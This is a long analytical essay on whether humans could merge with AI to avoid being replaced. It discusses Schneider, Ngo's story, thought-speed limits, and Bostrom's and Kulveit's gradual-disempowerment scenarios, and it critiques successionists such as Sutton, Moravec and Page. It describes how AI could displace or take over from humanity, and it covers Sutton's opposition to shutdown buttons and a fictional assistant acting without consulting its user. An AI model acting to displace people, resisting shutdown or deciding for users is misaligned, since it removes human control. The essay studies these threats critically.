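The philosopher Susan Schneider argues that some mergers would kill the person who wanted them. In two 2019 works, the New York Times essay *Should You Add a Microchip to Your Brain?* and the book *Artificial You*, she discusses a device from a short story by Greg Egan. In the story, doctors put a small computer called the jewel into a child's head, where it observes the brain for years until it can imitate the brain perfectly. As an adult, the owner has the brain removed and the jewel takes over.

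Schneider points out that the brain and the jewel exist side by side until the operation. The owner's experience has presumably been in the brain all along, and there is no reason to think that destroying the brain would move it to the jewel. The owner therefore dies, and something that behaves identically goes home to the family. She concludes more broadly that AI implants that support a working brain may be harmless, but if they go on replacing healthy tissue, at some point they may end the person's life. She gives no figure for how much replacement that would take.

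The jewel is a strong argument against copying, but a weaker one for the claim that slow replacement kills, because the jewel takes no part in its owner's thinking until the day it takes over completely. An implant that worked with the brain for 30 years would help produce the person's thoughts. On some accounts of personal survival that makes a difference, so Schneider's "may" is about right.

A follower of Clark and Chalmers could reply that people have never been only their brains. If Otto's notebook is already part of him, then a chip would extend him too, and it hardly matters whether the chip is inside or outside his skull. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks artificial parts are inherently foreign. It does not answer Schneider, because Otto adds a notebook to a living brain and she is worried about removing the brain. If Otto died, nobody would say that he lived on in the notebook.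 Clark and Chalmers also limited their argument to beliefs and thinking, and allowed that experience might depend only on what happens inside the head.

Both sides also say too little about where the added part comes from. If it grew out of one person's memories and habits, the enlarged mind might still be that person's. If it is a general-purpose AI system that also serves a million other customers, and it does 99% of the work, the result looks more like an AI system with a human adviser. Schneider's argument would not apply to this case, because no neurons would have been removed, but the human would be doing hardly any of the thinking.

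### *The Gentle Romance*

In the 2025 short story *The Gentle Romance*, Ngo imagines a slow merger that the hero wants at every step. A lonely programmer buys smart glasses and, some months later, switches on their assistant. He learns to read its messages as flickering images instead of words. Then he gets a service that predicts what he would think after longer reflection and speaks to him in his own voice. The voice seems arrogant at first. He realises it has learnt this from how he talks to himself, so he deliberately records kinder messages, and it becomes kinder.

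Brain scanners follow, and soon he can run copies of parts of his mind on distant computers. Repeatedly shutting down the copies troubles him, so after weeks of hesitation he gets an implant that can write their memories into his brain. He marries a woman named Elena. Over the next decade the artificial parts of his mind grow until his brain is a small part of it and a hindrance. He and Elena lie down in a hospital, their bodies die, and they carry on as software. Later they merge into one mind, raise three digital children, and join a hivemind made up of their friends.

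| Point in the story | Does he survive? | Does he steer? |
|---|---|---|
| A voice trained on him gives advice | Yes | Mostly, though it prompts him and settles some matters without him |
| An implant writes memories | Yes | Yes; he has to confirm every edit |
| His brain becomes a small component | Yes, while it lives | Only if the other parts want what he wants |
| His body dies | Disputed | Yes |
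| He and Elena become one mind | Doubtful, for both | Jointly |
| The hivemind | As an individual, according to the story | As one voice among many |

The two tests give the most sharply different results in the hospital. The man in Ngo's story has chosen to go, no one has pressed him, and the mind that continues has his aims and runs its own affairs, so the transition passes the test of control. But on Schneider's view, or any view that ties a person to a living brain, he may die here. Ngo writes that the man barely feels the transition, but that proves no more than the reports of Moravec's patient do.

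The tests disagree in the other direction much earlier, when he is still a healthy man wearing a pair of glasses. His artificial voice meets with other people's artificial voices and makes decisions without consulting him. It tells him to ask Elena out. In the opening pages, the assistant also correctly predicts that he will give up his body for virtual worlds and look back on his present self with love. The assistant may have judged his character well, but AI systems also advised him at nearly every step. If control requires goals that are not a foregone conclusion, as Chin and colleagues hold, it is unclear how much control he had.

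When the members of Ngo's hivemind cannot agree on whether to settle the stars, it splits temporarily so that each of them can decide alone. This counts strongly in the hivemind's favour. The hero is alone for the first time in decades and still knows what he wants. If he is the same person who put on the glasses, he has kept both his life and the power to leave, but if that person died in the hospital, it is someone else who has this freedom.

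The story's hero also merges under favorable conditions, all of which a real merger might lack. His added parts are mostly copies of himself, no company raises the price or changes the terms, and billions of people remain in their bodies without any apparent penalty.

### Checking who steers

People may never agree on whether a joined mind is still the original person. It is easier to investigate who controls it, and an engineer, a regulator or a prospective user could start by asking who sets the goals. The man at Davis decides what he wants to say, and the decoder estimates the words. A useful trial for a closer link would be to switch off the artificial part for a week and see whether the person still stands by the decisions they made with it on. Someone who regularly disowned those decisions would have been following the software. The trial might not detect this if the device had rewritten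 the person's memories or desires, because those changes would remain after it was switched off.

A veto is useful only if the user has time to use it. At Davis, the words appear on a screen and the user can correct them with his eyes or the cursor. He cannot inspect how the decoder recalibrates itself in the background, but he can see the result. If a cursor jumps to its target, the user can still veto the choice as long as he has to click. He cannot veto a system that acts within a hundredth of a second, or one that places a conclusion directly in his mind, unless its designers build in a pause, as they do for memory edits in Ngo's story.

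Users may find it hard to give up an implant, or may lose one they want to keep. The man at Davis can stop using the cursor or turn on a privacy mode that prevents recording, but he depends on carers to connect the equipment each day, and without it he loses his best means of speaking. Even an unrestricted right to unplug an implant helps a user less as the implant becomes more useful. In 2023 Jessica Hamzelou reported in MIT Technology Review on Rita Leggett, an Australian woman whose implant warned her of epileptic seizures. Leggett felt that she and the device had become one. The company behind it ran out of money, and surgeons removed the implant against her wishes. It had only read signals from her brain, so people can feel merged with a device even without a two-way link.

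The remaining question is who owns and updates the artificial part. Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris reported in IEEE Spectrum in 2022 that Second Sight had stopped supporting the artificial retinas it had fitted to more than 350 people, so some users could not get repairs. An implant joined to a commercial AI system would bring a further difficulty, because AI companies retire old models and alter the manners and opinions of new ones, sometimes within months. These changes are a nuisance to chatbot users, but if somebody's judgement ran partly on the model, they would change how that person thinks, at a time the company chose. The user would need a right to refuse the update, to keep the old version running, and to have someone else maintain it if the company closed.

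## Whether merging would let people keep up with AI

A person who merged with AI might keep full control of the combined mind and still lose all influence over the world, if AI systems with no human part could outthink every such mind. Many people who favour merging hope to prevent this. They expect machines to overtake unaided brains whatever anyone does, and see merging as the only way for humans to stay ahead.

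### The case for merging

Sam Altman made the argument briefly in his 2017 essay *The Merge*. Altman predicted that people would build superhuman AI unless they destroyed themselves first. He reasoned that if two species both want to be dominant and only one can be, they will come into conflict. Humanity could therefore serve as "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and fade into a side branch of evolution, or it could find a way to merge. With its unstated steps filled in, the argument is:

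1. AI systems will become far more capable than unaided people.
2. If people and AI systems stay separate, they will compete for the leading place and people will lose.
3. People who merge with AI systems will keep up with AI systems that have no human part.
4. People who have merged still continue humanity.
5. So people who want to avoid replacement should merge.

Elon Musk used the bootloader comparison before Altman did. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* quotes a post from August 2014 in which he hoped that people were "not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. Two years later he helped found Neuralink. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) quotes him saying in 2018 that the company's long-term purpose was to let people be "symbiotic with AI". He said that fingers were too slow for this.

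Ray Kurzweil presents merger more as a forecast than as a defence. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he expects AI to match people by 2029, and devices to connect human brains to computers in the cloud during the 2030s. By 2045 he expects people to have millions of times the computing power of a natural brain. They would then have nothing to keep up with, because they would be the most capable minds.

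Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, took up Altman's idea in *Humanity's Next Leap*, an early 2024 essay in Hyperdimensional. He expects everyone to command the equivalent of a ten-person company of AI workers, then a thousand-person one, and asks how people could oversee so many workers. He concludes that augmenting the brain is probably the only way, and focuses on devices that need no surgery, such as earphones that detect brain activity. Ball admits that nobody knows whether this would let people keep pace with AI, but thinks humans may lose their primacy if they don't try.

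Altman and Musk have since said things that fit the argument less well. In 2017 Altman wanted everyone on one team, but in *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay from June 2025, he expected some people to "plug in" and many to go on living much as they do now. Musk still makes large claims for implants. *Musk claims Neuralink could give humans superhuman abilities* (The News International, 2026) reports that he apparently promised "superhuman cybernetic abilities". But a month later he doubted that humans would still be in control in ten years, according to *Elon Musk on AI* (SmokingJoe, 2026), a forum user's summary of an interview with The Economist.

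In an October 2026 podcast, translated by the Chinese site Huxiu, Musk told his biographer Walter Isaacson that humans could not expect to control everything once machines thought far faster than people. He said superintelligence might treat people as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance without ruling them. As a safeguard, he proposed building AI that is curious and seeks truth, so that it would find human civilisation worth keeping. In the same month he said that serving as a bootloader for machine intelligence could count as a success for humanity. *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (IBTimes UK, 2026) describes this as a recasting of his old warning. His statements are consistent, since someone with an implant could be far ahead of other people and still far behind AI. But in that case the implant would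 not solve the problem he said Neuralink was meant to solve.

Even if merged people could keep up with AI, Altman's argument would still have a gap, because merging some people with some AI systems does not stop anyone from building others that have no human part. Those systems would still be the rival species in his argument. For everyone to be on one team, every capable AI system would have to be on it too.

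Strad, a recent graduate writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a more hopeful reason to merge, suggesting that an AI system that was part of us might share our aims more firmly than one programmed to share them. This is possible, but being joined to something does not give it your aims. A tapeworm lives inside its host without sharing its host's aims. Engineers would still have to give the artificial part aims that suited its owner, which they already find difficult with separate AI systems. Altman's own evidence that the merge has begun is worrying in this respect, since he writes that phones control people and that search engines "decide what we think".

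### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at Caltech, reviewed most of a century of measurements and concluded that people do not think much faster than they can type, contrary to what Musk's complaint about fingers assumes. They estimate that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits per second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. In the game Twenty Questions, twenty good questions can pick out one thing from about a million (2^20), so a player who thinks of the thing in a few seconds has produced about 20 bits in that time.

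A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or two a second. Words average about five characters. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, which gives

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Slow fingers do not explain the figure, because the rate is also low when people only have to memorise or recognise something. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors memorise a scrambled Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements, and one record holder memorised the scrambled one in 5.5 seconds, a rate of about 12 bits per second. Other tasks range from about 5 bits per second, for memorising strings of ones and zeros, to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. The cone cells in one eye can send about 1.6 billion bits per second, so the brain discards almost all of what it receives.

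Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second however many electrodes he had, and that a telephone would serve him as well. Neuralink's best cursor score, 11.32 bits per second, is already in that range, although the two figures are calculated differently. Implants can greatly help people who cannot speak or move, because without one they communicate far below the ordinary rate, but a healthy person would have much less to gain.

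The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei considers the study's findings "airtight" for conscious tasks, but thinks unconscious processes such as walking could have much higher rates (Case Western Reserve University, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study*, 2025). He is probably right, but faster control of walking would not help people keep up with AI in science or business, where they would need to make decisions faster.

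*The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* argues that the rate at which people perform tasks is a poor measure of their experience. Its author, Angle, runs Paradromics, so he has a commercial interest in the matter. He imagines a fairground game in which players throw a basketball into the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and into the right hoop when it shows a dog. Each decision carries one bit, but most of the fun is in watching, aiming and throwing. This is a good reason to build brain-computer interfaces that carry a lot of information for people who have lost their sight or movement, but it doesn't suggest that such interfaces would speed up thought. Angle accepts that people perform tasks at roughly 10 to 50 bits per second.

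Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, is more open to Musk's hope. All the measurements come from people using ordinary bodies, so they don't rule out a faster inner stream of plans or meanings that an implant might reach. Its speed is unknown, but Jiang doubts that it is orders of magnitude faster, partly because brains developed to control bodies. Mammal brains have grown several thousandfold over evolution, yet their main rhythms have hardly changed, perhaps because muscles still move at much the same speed.

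Jiang adds that even if an implant read more of the brain and detected many half-formed words, the person would still need time to choose one, unless the software chose for them.

Other evidence points to a limit of this kind. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) varied how uncertain volunteers were about what they would see and how long they saw it, and estimated the capacity of cognitive control at only 3 to 4 bits per second. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that neural engineering may never be able to get round the speed limit on conscious thought. He was right to say "may", because nobody knows why the limit exists. But even if the limit were 50 bits per second instead of 10, merged minds would still have to compete with machines thousands of times faster.

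### How small the human share would have to be

The limit applies to the brain, while the artificial part of a joined mind could run as fast as its hardware allowed. The speed of the whole depends on how often the artificial part has to wait for the brain. Computer engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law for problems of this kind. If a share h of each task must pass through the brain at its old speed, and the rest runs s times faster, the whole task speeds up by a factor of

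1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the artificial part runs 1,000 times faster than a brain and that a project would take an unaided person 1,000 hours.

| Share that passes through the brain | Speed-up | Hours for the whole project | Hours spent in the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 10 | 100.9 | 100 |
| 1% | About 91 | 11 | 10 |
| 0.1% | About 500 | 2 | 1 |
| None | 1,000 | 1 | 0 |

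When a tenth of the work passes through the brain, the project takes about 101 hours, 100 of them spent on the brain's part. Replacing the artificial part with one a million times faster than a brain would save less than an hour. If h is the share of the work that passes through the brain, the speed-up can never exceed 1/h, however good the AI becomes.

By the same formula, a joined mind can work at least half as fast as AI alone only if the human share is no more than 1/(s − 1). That limit is about 0.1% when AI is 1,000 times faster than a brain, and about one part in a million when it is a million times faster. The human share must therefore shrink towards zero to keep pace as AI gets faster. Similarly, if a person in 2045 has millions of times the computing power of a natural brain, as Kurzweil forecasts, the brain supplies less than a millionth of it.

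The illustration assumes that the brain and the artificial part take turns. If the person could consider the next decision while the AI carried out the last one, there would be less delay. With a human share of 0.1%, the project would then take about one hour instead of two, so the joined mind would keep up with an AI working alone. With a share of 10%, it would still take 100 hours. The formula also weights every hour equally, although the hour in which somebody decides what a project is for may matter more than all the rest.

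### How competition could remove the human part

If the human part of a merged mind slows the rest down, the mind's owner has a reason to use that part less. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* describes a scenario in which people who have uploaded their minds carry this process to its end. Engineers learn to separate an uploaded mind's abilities into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily, so they earn more. An upload then wonders why it should know arithmetic when it can hire an arithmetic module to do the accounts. Later it hires a language module to put its thoughts into words, and finally an executive module to examine its goals and manage its life.

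Each purchase makes sense on its own. Uploads that prefer to do things for themselves, like people who grow their own vegetables, lose out over time to uploads that buy everything. The result might be a rich and complex society in which no one is conscious. Bostrom would accept conscious machines in place of biological people, so he sees the disaster as having nobody left to benefit from the wealth.

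People with implants could buy the same services without uploading. They would presumably stay conscious because they would still have living brains, but their experience might have less and less to do with what their artificial parts did. Bostrom offers his scenario only as a possibility. It might not happen if, for example, a mathematics module had to fit its language module so closely that abilities worked best in bundles about the size of a human mind. He sees no strong reason to count on this, since the human mind's structure suits biological neurons and other hardware may favour other structures.

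Outcompeted people would not necessarily die out. Bostrom also describes a future in which their numbers don't fall but they own a shrinking share of the world's wealth. He questions whether they could protect even that share from their competitors forever.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a further problem, which he calls the second transition. If people emulated human brains before anyone built AI that surpassed humans, the emulations would be fast and able researchers, and would probably go on to build such AI themselves. Humanity would then face a second dangerous change, from emulations to AI, after already going through the one from brains to emulations. Merged people would be in the same position, because the more intelligent merging made them, the sooner they could build AI that could work without them.

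Merging might still be worthwhile if merged people handled the arrival of stronger AI better than unaided people would. Suppose, for illustration, that building superhuman AI has a 20% chance of ending in disaster if ordinary people do it and a 10% chance if merged people do it. If merging carries its own 10% risk of disaster, the chance of getting through both stages is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Merging first would then reduce the total risk only from 20% to 19%. Advocates of merging need to show that it would be fairly safe and would make the next step much safer.

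*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose their influence without a sudden takeover. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well largely because they cannot run without people. Employers need workers, and businesses need customers with money. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of national income, and household spending about 70%. Governments depend on taxes from their citizens, so they have to keep them fairly content.

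Once AI can do most of the work, these incentives weaken. A company that checks every decision with a human loses business to one that doesn't. Wages fall, so people's spending has less influence on what companies make. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies no longer depends on voters for revenue, so it has less reason to listen to them. If voters ask it to share out the wealth, they come to depend on it for their income. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder outcome, in which people stay well off but have little influence over events, from a harsher one, in which AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford food.

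The same incentives would apply inside a joined mind. An employer would get more from a merged worker who approved the AI part's decisions once a week than from one who approved each one individually. The worker might voluntarily agree to this for higher pay.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A long technical stall or a successful ban would stop them from unfolding. But a stall would also weaken the case for merging, since people would have less to keep up with. Anyone who thinks merging is urgent already expects this progress.

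### Emulated people who keep up for a time

The economist Robin Hanson describes a future in which minds that began as human do stay competitive. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) is about "ems", people whose brains have been scanned and emulated. Hanson's typical em runs about 1,000 times faster than a biological brain. This removes the delay in the illustration above, because the human part of the task speeds up as much as the rest.

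A living brain cannot speed up in this way, so Hanson's example supports uploading more than merger, and it raises all the doubts about whether an upload is the same person. Even with uploading, humanity in general would not keep up. As Kulveit and colleagues summarise the book, competition would produce a population of mostly short-lived copies of a few extremely productive people. Biological humans would have to live on their investments, and most of the eight billion people now alive would have no em descendants of any importance.

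Easy copying would also make it hard for ems to stay prosperous. *The Future of Human Evolution* notes that a population of uploads could double in days, much faster than any economy can grow. Wages would then fall until an em earned barely enough to pay for the computer it ran on, and a government that promised every copy an income would soon go bankrupt. Ems with nothing to spare could hardly afford to keep an ability they could hire more cheaply, so Hanson's world could turn into Bostrom's.

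Hanson suggests that the age of ems might last only a calendar year or two. A typical em would experience that as a thousand years or more, so in one sense it would be a long reprieve. But the forecast depends on brain emulation arriving before AI can do most human work. At the end of 2026, the most complete model of an entire brain is of a fruit fly's, and it cannot learn, while AI systems already do a good deal of skilled work. AI now looks more likely to arrive at that point first.

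### AI that designs the merger

Merger has the same problem with timing. According to SmokingJoe's summary, Musk expects AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence in roughly five years. Neuralink's first human implant came eight years after the company was founded and lets the user move a cursor. A founder of Merge Labs expects a proper two-way link to take many years. Even if AI takes ten years longer than Musk expects, it may well far surpass people before any link exists that could help them match it.

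An AI that had become the best engineer available would probably design the link between brains and machines. If people could trust it to write to their brains, they could presumably trust it in general and would not need to merge to protect themselves, though they might still choose to for pleasure or curiosity. If they could not trust it, letting it rewrite their thoughts would be one of the most dangerous things they could do. Merging as a defence therefore makes most sense before AI becomes that capable, when the links are likely to be poor.

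Some AI systems would fall between these extremes, able enough to help and limited enough for people to check. Ball points out that AI is good at finding meaning in crude signals. It might make a cheap headset as useful as today's implants, and he imagines a system that could turn a half-formed idea into a finished essay within seconds. Such help could bring good brain-computer links much sooner, but it would not make people decide faster. In the essay example, the extra speed would come from the AI doing the research and writing, while the person would have the idea and read the result.

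### Who could merge, and whether they would be free to refuse

Altman's "one team" would have to include nearly everyone. If surgeons could fit ten million brain implants a year, it would take them 800 years to reach eight billion people. Surgical robots, or devices that need no surgery, could shorten that a great deal, but the first users would still have years to pull ahead. Merged people would also be unequal to one another, because each person's artificial part would run on computers that somebody has to pay for. A billionaire could think with a thousand times as much hardware as a teacher, and the companies that owned the hardware might gain the most.

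Ball hopes people will be able to opt out of merging, but he is not sure they can, and this worries him most. He thinks those who merge are likely to outcompete those who don't, "perhaps comically so", and doubts that markets alone would protect the rest. He therefore expects governments will have to step in, although he is deeply sceptical of regulating the merge itself. Protection would probably mean reserving some jobs, votes or land for people who had not merged, and stopping merged people from taking them. A government strong enough to do that might also be able to restrain AI systems, in which case people would have less need to merge.

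The computer scientist Stuart Russell objects to merging as a way to keep up with AI. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he writes that if people need brain surgery merely to survive the threat from their own technology, "perhaps we've made a mistake somewhere along the line". His objection would also apply to a headset that required no surgery, since people would still have to alter their minds because of something that other people chose to build. Their consent would be like that of a worker who agrees to a pay cut because the factory will otherwise close.

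Altman would answer that the mistake, if it is one, is unavoidable, because science eventually achieves whatever the laws of physics allow. Ball thinks that hard limits on AI would require governments to police software all over the world, through surveillance and eventually violence. Those are serious harms, but Altman ends his essay by calling for worldwide coordination to prepare for the merge, and he can hardly expect the world to cooperate on that while assuming that it could never cooperate to slow AI down. Merging might still work even if Russell's objection is sound, but it should be weighed against not building the rival AI in the first place.

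### Judgment, and rules that hold AI back

Advocates of merging can reply that speed is the wrong measure. A judge may need only a few seconds to announce a verdict, and a client who tells an architect "no, I want to see the sea" conveys very little information but changes the whole house. People also know best what they want. A joined mind in which the human part did 0.1% of the work could still be human if that 0.1% included choosing the goals. Ball makes a similar point when he compares everyone to the head of a vast company, whose success would depend on how good their chosen goals were.

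Chess gives some evidence about how long human judgment stays useful. In 2005, two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won an online tournament that was open to any combination of people and computers. They beat teams that included grandmasters because they were better at guiding their three computers. For some years a good human partner made a chess program stronger. As the programs improved, human help added very little, and overruling the program was usually a mistake. But chess has a fixed goal, so this is evidence only about judging how to reach a goal. People can still decide whether to play at all, and no program can show that they are wrong to care more about playing beautifully than about winning.

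Human judgment is therefore likely to remain useful longest in choosing goals. This is the best reply to the argument from speed, but it gives little support to merging, because people can tell a machine what they want without an implant. If a few good decisions are enough to steer AI, people can make them by speaking or typing at their current 10 bits per second. An implant might help them understand what they are deciding, as a good adviser would, but they could still take part without an implant.

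Choosing the goals also gives people power only as long as the AI follows their choices. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of English landowners, who began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and lost much of their power to entrepreneurs who understood the new economy better. People who owned the AI systems but no longer understood them might similarly lose control while keeping formal authority.

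Rules might limit AI so that people would not have to match its full speed. Chess tournaments still take place, and some players earn a living from them, because the rules forbid players to consult a computer. Governments could require human approval for important decisions, tax AI companies to pay for human work, or forbid AI systems to own property. Kulveit and colleagues list measures like these but expect them to be mostly stopgaps. Each requires giving up something valuable, and the more people have to give up, the more they gain by evading the rules. A country that obeyed the rules could also fall behind one that did not. Global control, which Bostrom thinks might be needed, would prevent this, but an authority that strong would have dangers of its own.

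Kulveit and colleagues also suggest AI delegates, systems that would represent people's interests faithfully and at machine speed. These might provide much of the benefit expected from merger without altering anyone's brain. Both delegates and a safe merger would require AI whose goals reliably match its owner's.

### When merger avoids, delays or hides replacement

Merger could prevent replacement if the human part chose the goals and could change them later, and if people did not lose everything by taking the time to do so. The last condition depends on what everyone else does, because a merged person who stopped to think for a day would fall behind rivals who never stopped, unless the rules made the rivals wait too. People who declined to merge would need protection, or many of those now alive would lose their place in the world even if humanity as a whole kept its own. So merger prevents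 replacement only in a world that also restrains AI systems with no human part. Merger could bring great benefits there, but the restraint would be the main protection against replacement.

Without that restraint, merger would probably delay replacement. People would stay useful for as long as the brain contributed something that AI could not supply more cheaply, and the share of work that passed through the brain would shrink as AI improved. A delay could still be valuable, because twenty more years might be enough for researchers to learn how to make AI trustworthy or for governments to agree on limits. It would be much less valuable if merged people used those years to build stronger AI, as Bostrom's second transition suggests they might. Anyone who supports merging as a way to gain time should therefore say how people should use it.

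Merger would hide replacement if the artificial part came to choose the goals while the person kept their human body, name and legal rights. Elections would still have human voters, and companies would still have human directors. These people might sincerely say they had never felt more like themselves. Kulveit and colleagues list an open research question about how to tell AI that adds to human abilities from AI that displaces human influence. Merger would make that question harder to answer.

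They propose, for example, measuring AI's share of the economy separately from those of labour and capital. If a merged accountant's implant did 99.9% of the work, statisticians would probably still record the whole salary as payment for human labour. Labour's recorded share could stay high long after human brains had stopped contributing much. Investigators would learn more by recording how often merged people overruled their artificial parts, and whether those who did kept their jobs.

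## What supporters of AI succession endorse

Altman and Kurzweil recommend merging with AI because they want people to share in whatever comes next. Some supporters of AI succession want the opposite, a world in which AI systems take over and people make way for them, and supporters in general have a reputation for wanting this. Others are thinking partly of merged, uploaded or enhanced people, but a short quotation can easily leave out the words that show it.

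People who predict that AI will succeed humanity do not necessarily favour it. Someone who would let AI govern (control successionism) may still reject experiential successionism, the view that a world without human experience would be just as good. Speakers seldom say which of these they mean, so their other remarks on the same occasion, especially about people now alive, can help show what they endorse.

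### Sutton's forecast

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, helped to found reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. He won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable". Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, published the whole conversation, in which Sutton gave four premises:

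1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

Patel accepted all four. The first rules out a worldwide decision to stop, but the argument depends mostly on the fourth, which links intelligence to power. Humans are far more intelligent than other animals and hold nearly all the power. The cleverest people seldom hold the most power, but this is weak evidence against the link, because people differ very little in intelligence compared with the gap between humans and other animals.

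All four premises could be true without AI replacing humans outright. If enhanced or merged people became the most intelligent beings on Earth, the premises would hold and human beings would still be in charge. Sutton allows for this, since he expects succession either to AI or to "AI-enabled, augmented humans". To predict outright replacement, he would have to add that AI systems with no human part will outperform every augmented person. The brain's slowness is some reason to believe that, but Sutton did not argue for it.

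Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes a 2023 talk in which Sutton called it inevitable that people would augment themselves through technology. He also warned against keeping AI agents in an inferior position, because they might eventually assert their place as our "successors".

Sutton approves of the succession he predicts, though he told Patel that it could turn out well or badly. He gives two reasons to think positively about it. First, people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, so building an intelligent one would be a great success for science and the humanities. Second, he takes what he calls the point of view of the universe and divides its history into four great stages, in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now producing designed beings. Living things copy themselves without understanding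 how they work, as parents can have an intelligent child without knowing what intelligence is, but the designers of a mind would understand it and could change it. In the summary of another talk, *The future of AI*, Sutton urged people to embrace AI "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

The second reason is weaker than it sounds. A new stage in the history of the universe isn't better just because it comes later, and it might be terrible. Present AI systems also fit the description badly. Engineers train them on huge amounts of data and then struggle to explain what they do, so in this respect the systems are more like children than buildings.

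Sutton's main concern is that people avoid centralised control of AI based on fear, just as he would want them to avoid it in human politics. In the 2023 talk he suggested treating some AI systems as citizens rather than tools, with an exception for systems such as self-driving cars. He thought it would be unethical to keep powerful AI systems as slaves. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who spoke with him, added that history contains virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones, and Sutton agreed. The dodo is an obvious counterexample, and the Neanderthals may be another.

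### Whether kinship is a choice

Sutton told Patel that people can choose whether to count AI systems as part of humanity. They can call the systems their offspring and celebrate what the systems achieve, or they can say "they're not us" and be horrified. He found it odd that people could choose an attitude they hold so strongly.

Patel replied that kinship with AI systems would not make it safe to give them power. The Nazis were human, he said, and anyone who learned that the next generation would be Nazis would worry about handing the world to them. Sutton answered that most people already have little influence over governments or nuclear weapons. He also thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad", which makes him open to change. Patel pointed out that a Russian who disliked the tsar would still have had good reason to ask what kind of change the Bolsheviks had in mind.

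Patel's argument is stronger. People with little influence can still lose it, as voters would if a country abolished elections. The choice Sutton describes also affects only one of the tests of whether humanity continues. People could decide to count AI systems as descendants by calling them our offspring, but this would not keep anybody alive or improve the systems' values.

Patel proposed treating AI as good parents treat children, teaching it to be honest and ready to refuse harmful requests, but not planning its whole life. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone could agree on. He then suggested that if there is change, "we want it to be voluntary rather than imposed on people".

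His wish for succession to be voluntary is hard to reconcile with his first premise. If nobody can coordinate humanity well enough to prevent succession, it is unclear who could ensure that it is voluntary. Someone could refuse a brain implant but would still have to live in a world where others have built superintelligence.

Sutton has also made remarks that suggest he cares less about consent. David A. Price called people with such views the "cheerful apocalyptics" in a Wall Street Journal essay, which Landymore recounts in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* and Slashdot quotes in part in *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. Sutton asked Price whether parents would want a button that turned off a child who did the wrong thing. When Price asked whether he would be at peace with AI systems deciding to wipe out humanity, Sutton said that he didn't think there was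 "anything sacred about human DNA". That sounds more like a yes than a no, and extermination would not be a voluntary change.

### Moravec's mind children

The roboticist Hans Moravec compared machines to children long before Sutton did, in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He expected robots to become as complex as people within about a century and then surpass them. People would benefit from the robots' work for a time. Eventually the robots would go off to seek their fortunes, as grown children do, and their aged parents would "silently fade away". Moravec thought very little need be lost, because the robots could remember almost everything about us.

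Hans Moravec predicted that intelligent machines would succeed humanity, and he approved. In *Robot* (1999), he called these machines humanity's best hope for a long-term future and argued that people should bow out when they could no longer contribute. He thought people could probably arrange a comfortable retirement first, perhaps by building tame superintelligences to look after them.

Yet *Mind Children* also describes a gradual uploading operation, which Moravec offered to readers who wanted to share in the machines' future. The book therefore covers two of the four futures, uploading for those who choose it and replacement for humanity in general. These might have become alike over time, since he expected uploaded minds to keep changing until they had little in common with the humans they came from.

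Moravec's comparison of humanity to ageing parents makes replacement seem gentler than it might be. Parents fade because their bodies wear out, whether or not they have children, but a species has no such fixed lifespan. As long as people kept having babies, humanity would fade only if something reduced their numbers or pushed them aside, and the comparison leaves out what that would be.

### Freedom for digital minds

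Google co-founder Larry Page is probably the most powerful person associated with successionism, but the evidence about his views is second-hand. Torres says Page believes that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome will almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free. This wording comes from *Life 3.0* (2017), where the physicist Max Tegmark summarised Page's position after hearing him argue with Elon Musk.

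Musk gave his own version on 1 December 2026 in an interview for Tablet magazine, which the Chinese site Huxiu published in translation. He said he used to stay at Page's house once or twice a month, and they talked about the future of AI dozens of times. At Musk's birthday party in the Napa Valley, he told Page that people must make sure there are still humans in the future, and not only machine consciousness. Page called him a speciesist, someone who unfairly favours one species. Musk asked him whose side he was on. Musk says this was the last straw. He says he helped to found OpenAI because Google had most of the best researchers, computers and money, and Page, who was in charge, did not seem to care whether humanity survived.

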